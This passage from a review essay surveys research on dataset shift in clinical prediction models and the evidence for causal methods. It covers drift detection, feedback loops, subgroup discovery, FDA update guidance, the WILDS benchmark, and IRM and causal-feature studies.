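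The detector found shifts between age groups, between types of hospital, and after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. The change in ordering coincided with a 0.12 drop in AUC for patients with respiratory disease. The detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which is used to detect heart damage, or for the pandemic as a whole. It did find one for April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but not the other way round.

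Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by an alarm worked better than updates on a fixed schedule, and the best version used the previous 60 days of data. Longer training periods made the model forget what it had learned earlier, and adding more community hospital data made it steadily worse at academic hospitals.

The researchers report that alarm-triggered updating raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with an unchanged model. A gain that large is hard to believe. A perfect model scores 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, yet the researchers found no overall shift for the pandemic, and training on data from all seven hospitals improved the AUC by only 0.04. The figure may be a misprint. The result is better evidence that updating helped than of how much, and the researchers also appear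 to have tuned the update settings on the same 18 months.

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period at one Boston hospital, using records of more than 40,000 patients from 2008 to 2019. The researchers trained separate models on each year's data to predict deaths in hospital, and tested them on all the other years. Both the data and the models' performance split into two periods, before and after the hospital adopted a new diagnosis coding system, even though the researchers had grouped the old and new codes into common categories. This supports the idea that changes in the data can warn of changes in performance, but it is an easy test, because the hospital would have known about the new codes without a detector.

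### When the model changes its own data

Neither study could test for feedback loops, because both used old records and no doctor had acted on the models' predictions. Suppose a deployed tool flags 1,000 patients as having a 30% risk of deterioration, and early treatment cuts the number who deteriorate from 300 to 100. When predictions are compared with outcomes, the tool will appear to overstate risk threefold. If engineers then lower the estimate to 10%, similar patients may no longer trigger an alert, and 300 in every 1,000 will deteriorate again. Otokiti and colleagues noted that models that improve outcomes more are likely to degrade faster.

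The monitor in this example measures the wrong quantity, because judging the original prediction requires knowing what would have happened without the alert. A hospital could find out by hiding the alert for a few randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to justify if the alert saves lives. The alternative is to estimate the untreated risk from ordinary records, which requires causal assumptions like those behind graph surgery. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Pirracchio, Xia and colleagues (2023) simulated six monitoring procedures, combining three criteria with two sources of data, and found that the procedures differed in performance. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a method for detecting whether the model or something external caused a shift.

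### Finding the patients a model serves badly

Monitoring can also miss failures in small groups. Subbaswamy and Saria worked on this problem with researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presented a method called AFISP, which searches a test dataset for the subset of patients on whom a model performs worst and then looks for short descriptions of them.

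They tried AFISP on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate, using data from 60,998 stays at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. The model's overall AUC was 0.986. From 91 characteristics, including illnesses, age and route of admission, AFISP identified 13 groups for which the model's AUC was significantly lower than the overall AUC of a simpler reference model. The lowest was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease.

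Part of that gap may come from the measure. Easy comparisons between very sick patients and fairly healthy ones raise the overall AUC, and a group of seriously ill people has fewer of them. But some of the gap came from a real weakness in the model, because retraining it with more patients from the worst group largely closed the gap.

An exhaustive search of all 34,716 combinations of up to two characteristics found 748 weak groups, including all 13 that AFISP found. In simulations with one planted weak group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, though AFISP was much faster when there were many characteristics. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggested running AFISP again after deployment as new records come in, though it cannot find a group that is missing from the data.

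### The FDA's position on updates

Developers of medical devices also need to know which updates regulators will allow. The FDA lets manufacturers describe future changes to an AI device in a predetermined change control plan when they apply to sell it. The agency issued final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Manufacturers have to foresee their updates to write such a plan, much as developers have to foresee shifts to use graph surgery.

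The FDA's position on monitoring is less settled. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. MedTech Dive reported that the guidance also covers monitoring after deployment. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. The agency is at an earlier stage with devices that use generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to evaluate and monitor them, and it has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

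## Later tests of the causal approach and its place in teaching, 2019 to 2026

The tutorial's case for causal methods rests on three claims: shifts in environment cause failures, causal graphs help people describe those shifts, and predictors designed with causal knowledge do better in practice. A reader can accept the first two and still doubt the third, and much of the later evidence supports that position.

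Saria and Subbaswamy's later work mostly supports the second claim. They argued for shift-stable models in medicine in *From development to deployment* (2020), and their framework paper with Bryant Chen gives a good example of what a graph can do. They discuss a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia using hospital patients' records. The model learned that asthma lowered the risk, because the hospital was more likely to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But the original study was meant to help decide whom to admit, before anyone has received that care.

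On a causal graph, the developer marks the arrow from asthma to intensive care as one that may change. The graph shows that a model can predict deaths without relying on the admission policy if it is also given data on who received intensive care.

### Testing a finished model under a chosen shift

A regulator usually receives a finished model and may have data from only one hospital. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria's *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), written with FDA funding, proposed a way to test such a model without collecting new data. The reviewer names the variables whose distribution should stay fixed (*Z*) and those that may change (*W*). If the reviewer is studying a change in how doctors order a lab test, for example, *Z* would include patients' demographics and whether they have the disease, and *W* would be whether they were tested.

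The method then looks for the part of the existing data on which the model does worst. If *k* is the share of patients to keep, the worst-case loss is

$$R = \max_h \; \frac{1}{k}\,E[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[h(W,Z)\mid Z]=k$$

Here *μ(W, Z)* is the model's average loss on patients with those values, and *h(W, Z)* is the fraction of them to keep. The constraint requires keeping the same share of every kind of patient in *Z*, so the method can change who has the test but not who is ill.

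In an invented example, a reviewer has 1,000 patients and looks for the worst half:

| Patients | All patients | Errors | Worst half | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, had the test | 150 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| Sick, no test | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Healthy, had the test | 80 | 16 | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy, no test | 720 | 36 | 320 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 87 | 500 | 57 |

The error rate rises from 8.7% to 11.4%, while the share of sick patients stays at 20%. Without the constraint, the worst half would have an error rate of 12.4%, but 40% of its patients would be sick, so the reviewer would be changing the patient population as well as the testing policy.

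When there are many variables, the reviewer has to estimate *μ* by machine learning, which can bias the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues derived a correction and proved that, under certain conditions, the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients.

They tried the method on models that diagnose sepsis, trained on data from 278,947 emergency department visits at one hospital. Doctors there ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. In a held-out sample of 10,000 patients from the first hospital, the test rate reached 23% when the researchers kept only the worst 39%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subsample was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

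This is encouraging, but the method estimates the lowest accuracy that a shift of that size could cause, so a higher accuracy at the second hospital would also have been consistent with the estimate. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right about 98% of the time.

The researchers also compared an ordinary model with one built by graph surgery. The surgery model performed better on its worst subsamples, but the difference was statistically significant only for subsamples containing a tenth of the patients or fewer. Doubling the rate of testing reduced the ordinary model's performance only slightly. That model performed worst where doctors tested widely instead of selecting patients who seemed ill, and a regulator could put this kind of condition on a warning label. The method can't assess situations missing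 from the data, so emergency department records, for instance, can't be used to assess how a model would perform in intensive care.

### Benchmarks with many environments

The best evidence that shifts cause failures comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets. Standard models did worse after the shift on all ten. New cases can simply be harder, so where possible the researchers compared each model with one trained partly on data from the new environment. In detecting heads of wheat in photographs of North American fields, a model trained with some of those fields scored 63.3%, and one trained without them scored 49.6%. In detecting tumours, accuracy was 93.2% on slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new hospital, but some of that gap may be because the new slides were harder.

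Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which shifts caused large drops in performance. They left out tasks on which a real shift did little harm, such as object recognition for self-driving cars in different places. WILDS therefore shows that shifts can do serious harm, but not how often they do.

Methods that search for a stable predictor did less well on the benchmark. One of these, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a way of representing the data that makes the same simple classifier the best one in every training environment. It scored lower than ordinary training on eight of the nine datasets where the researchers tried it, although some of the differences were small. It scored higher only at spotting toxic online comments, and that gain came from sampling a minority group more heavily during training.

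Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already found something similar in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, hiding one environment at a time and training on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose the settings using data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the hidden environments, compared with 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method.

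One of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the answer, but in a different way in each environment. IRM is designed for this kind of problem, so the table lists Colored MNIST separately from the other six. The lower two rows show the results when the researchers chose the settings using data from the hidden environment.

| Method and data used to choose settings | Coloured digits | Average of the other six |
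|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, training environments | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| IRM, training environments | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training, hidden environment | 58.5% | 70.7% |
| IRM, hidden environment | 70.2% | 69.0% |

IRM's large advantage on the coloured digits depended on choosing its settings with data from the environment it was tested on. A developer who has no data from the next hospital could not choose settings this way.

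### When experts choose the causes

Unlike IRM, which learns stable patterns from the data, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used expert knowledge to choose the features in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*. They collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different environments. For each task, they sorted the features by their relation to the outcome, based on published research and, in some cases, consultation with a medical practitioner.

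For diabetes, they labelled four of the 25 features as causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Their broader group of 17 "arguably causal" features included obesity and diet, which may cause diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis. They counted high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in the new environment, within statistical error. Models that used only arguably causal features came next, and those that used only clear causes came last. The full models also lost significantly less accuracy in the move in seven tasks. Causal models had the advantage in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model was stable because it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

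Part of the reason is that the causal models had little information to predict from. In seven tasks they mostly predicted the more common outcome. For the two tasks based on intensive care records, Nastl and Hardt labelled only five of 7,491 features as clear causes. However, they also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and a subset significantly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. The better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether students answer correctly.

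Nastl and Hardt concluded that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs, but they did not think they had refuted the theory. They said supporters of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks on which those methods perform better, and suggested the pneumonia problem as one candidate.

### What the tested methods did not know

Supporters can reply that many of these algorithms had no information about what was going to change. An example in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. An outcome has two causes and two symptoms. At the target site, both causes and the first symptom shift by an amount *t*, while the second symptom still depends on the outcome in the same way. The table gives the mean squared error at the target site for three models trained on plenty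 of data from the original site.

| Features used | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 3 | *t* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| The two causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A developer who knows which symptom will shift can choose the third model, but an algorithm has to learn this from the training environments. If those differ only in the first cause, nothing in them shows that the first symptom will shift, and IRM learns the same model as ordinary training.

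The reply fairly answers the IRM results in the two benchmarks, since the algorithm was given each case's environment but no causal graph. It only partly answers Nastl and Hardt, who did supply expert knowledge, though of causes rather than of what will change. In Kostin and colleagues' example, a model that uses only the causes has twice the error of the best stable model. Graph surgery doesn't discard symptoms, and Saria and Subbaswamy used chest pain to predict lung cancer. Nastl and Hardt therefore tested a cruder rule than the one the tutorial taught.

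The reply doesn't account for graph surgery's mixed results on the bicycle rental data, because Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria drew that graph and marked the shifts themselves. If they drew it wrongly, other developers could easily make similar mistakes.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, objected to Nastl and Hardt's study on different grounds. They checked how far each feature's relation to the outcome had changed between environments in the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many of the supposed causes had changed the most, including race and place of birth in the income data. Many of the other features had hardly changed, so it made sense to use them. Machlanski and colleagues concluded that the causal labels were wrong or that unrecorded causes were interfering. This defends the theory,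 but it is a problem for anyone who wants to apply it, because Nastl and Hardt had chosen their labels carefully from the available research.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome of the form

$$y = ax + s\,(b_1r_1 + b_2r_2 + \cdots) + \text{noise}$$

where *x* is the cause, the *r* terms are other features, and *s* is 1 in training. With *s* still at 1, the model with all the features won. When they changed *s* to −1, the model that used only *x* won. The crossing point is easy to work out if *x* and the other features are unrelated. Let *v* be the variance of the sum in brackets. The full model's extra error is then *(s − 1)²v* and the causal model's is *s²v*, so the causal model wins only when *s* is below ½. The other features have to lose more than half their influence before it pays to ignore them.

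Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derived a similar condition for benchmarks. A dataset is a useful test of causal methods only if the misleading correlations reverse or become weak enough in the new environment. The condition is reasonable, but it means that good results on such a dataset are little evidence of how often developers will meet such shifts.

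Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for methods meant to limit the worst case. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) presents a method based on causal structure. The method was only competitive on average, but in the worst environment it beat every method it was compared with. This is what we would expect if the tutorial's argument were right.

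### A few cases from the new site

The tutorial contrasted methods that use data from the target environment with methods that don't. Hospitals are often in between, with thousands of old records and a handful of new patients with known outcomes. Kostin and colleagues asked how much causal knowledge helps in that situation.

Their procedure starts with a list of sets of features that might be stable, and trains a candidate linear model on each set using the old data. It also trains a model on half of the new cases and drops any candidate that differs too much from it. If no candidates are left, it uses the model trained on the new cases. Otherwise, it combines the remaining candidates using the other half of the new cases, drops those far from the combination, and repeats.

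Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of new cases needed to pick the better of two candidates grows in inverse proportion to the gap between their errors, and that no algorithm can reliably choose with fewer. In the example above, the gap between the full model and the best stable one is 0.83 when *t* is 3, but 0.06 when *t* is 1. Telling them apart at the smaller shift therefore takes about 15 times as many cases, though a wrong choice there also adds much less error.

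In simulations of this example, the procedure did worse than the stable model at medium shifts when it had only four new cases. Eight cases helped considerably. At large shifts, the procedure found the stable model even when the list contained every possible set of features, which means it had no causal knowledge. So a few labelled cases can sometimes replace the graph, at least with four features and linear relationships. With more features, the guarantee requires more cases.

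Kostin and colleagues also had trouble finding stable features in practice. In an experiment on the activity of ten genes, no set of features passed the test for stability across the training environments, so they gave the procedure all 512 possible sets.

### Talks and lectures

Saria gave talks related to the tutorial at workshops of the machine learning conferences ICLR and ICML in 2019, and Subbaswamy used the framework again in a talk at the University of Maryland in 2020. Their framework paper also cites the tutorial as an example of the growing interest in safety and reliability.

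Lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) give some evidence of wider influence. In spring 2019, MIT's lecture on dataset shift covered transfer learning, which adapts a model to a new task or environment, and defences against adversarial inputs. The 2022 and 2023 versions used a causal graph of sepsis and lab-test ordering from a 2021 paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues, probably the study of finished models described above, which was published in conference proceedings that year. The 2023 reading list also included a 2021 paper by Finlayson and colleagues, including Subbaswamy and Saria. MIT's teachers therefore used the pair's later research, but the lectures are not evidence that the tutorial itself influenced them.

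Teachers in 2019 could also choose the scheme in *Safe Machine Learning*, Silvia Chiappa and Jan Leike's ICML tutorial that year, which divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Robustness overlaps with Saria and Subbaswamy's prevention, and assurance with their monitoring, but specification has no counterpart in Saria and Subbaswamy's scheme. Chiappa and Leike had no separate heading for maintenance, which matters a great deal to a hospital that will use the same model for years.
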